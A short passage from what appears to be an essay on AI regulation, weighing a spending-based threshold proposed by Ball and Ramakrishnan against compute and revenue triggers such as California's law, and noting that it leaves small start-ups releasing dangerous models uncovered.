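Its weakness is that it does not cover small developers with dangerous models. If a start-up that spends $20 million a year had trained the small model in the example and released its parameters, the $1 billion rule would not apply, however good the model was at hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this limit because they are concerned with new dangers at the frontier and do not want to abolish other kinds of rules. California's law already combines the two approaches, using compute to identify models and revenue to identify the companies with the most duties. It would still not cover the start-up, because that would require a trigger based on predicted or proven danger.
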